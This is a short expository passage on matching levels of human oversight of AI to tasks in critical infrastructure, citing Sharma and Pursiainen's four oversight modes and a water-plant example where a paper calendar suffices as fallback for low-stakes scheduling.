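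Not every use of AI needs so much protection. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure and match them to sectors according to task complexity, risk and the severity of the consequences. They favour limits on an AI's autonomy because a crisis that spreads from one system to another may be unlike anything in its training data. These factors vary just as much between tasks within one plant. If the water plant's AI also schedules the repainting of railings, a paper calendar is an adequate fallback for that task.
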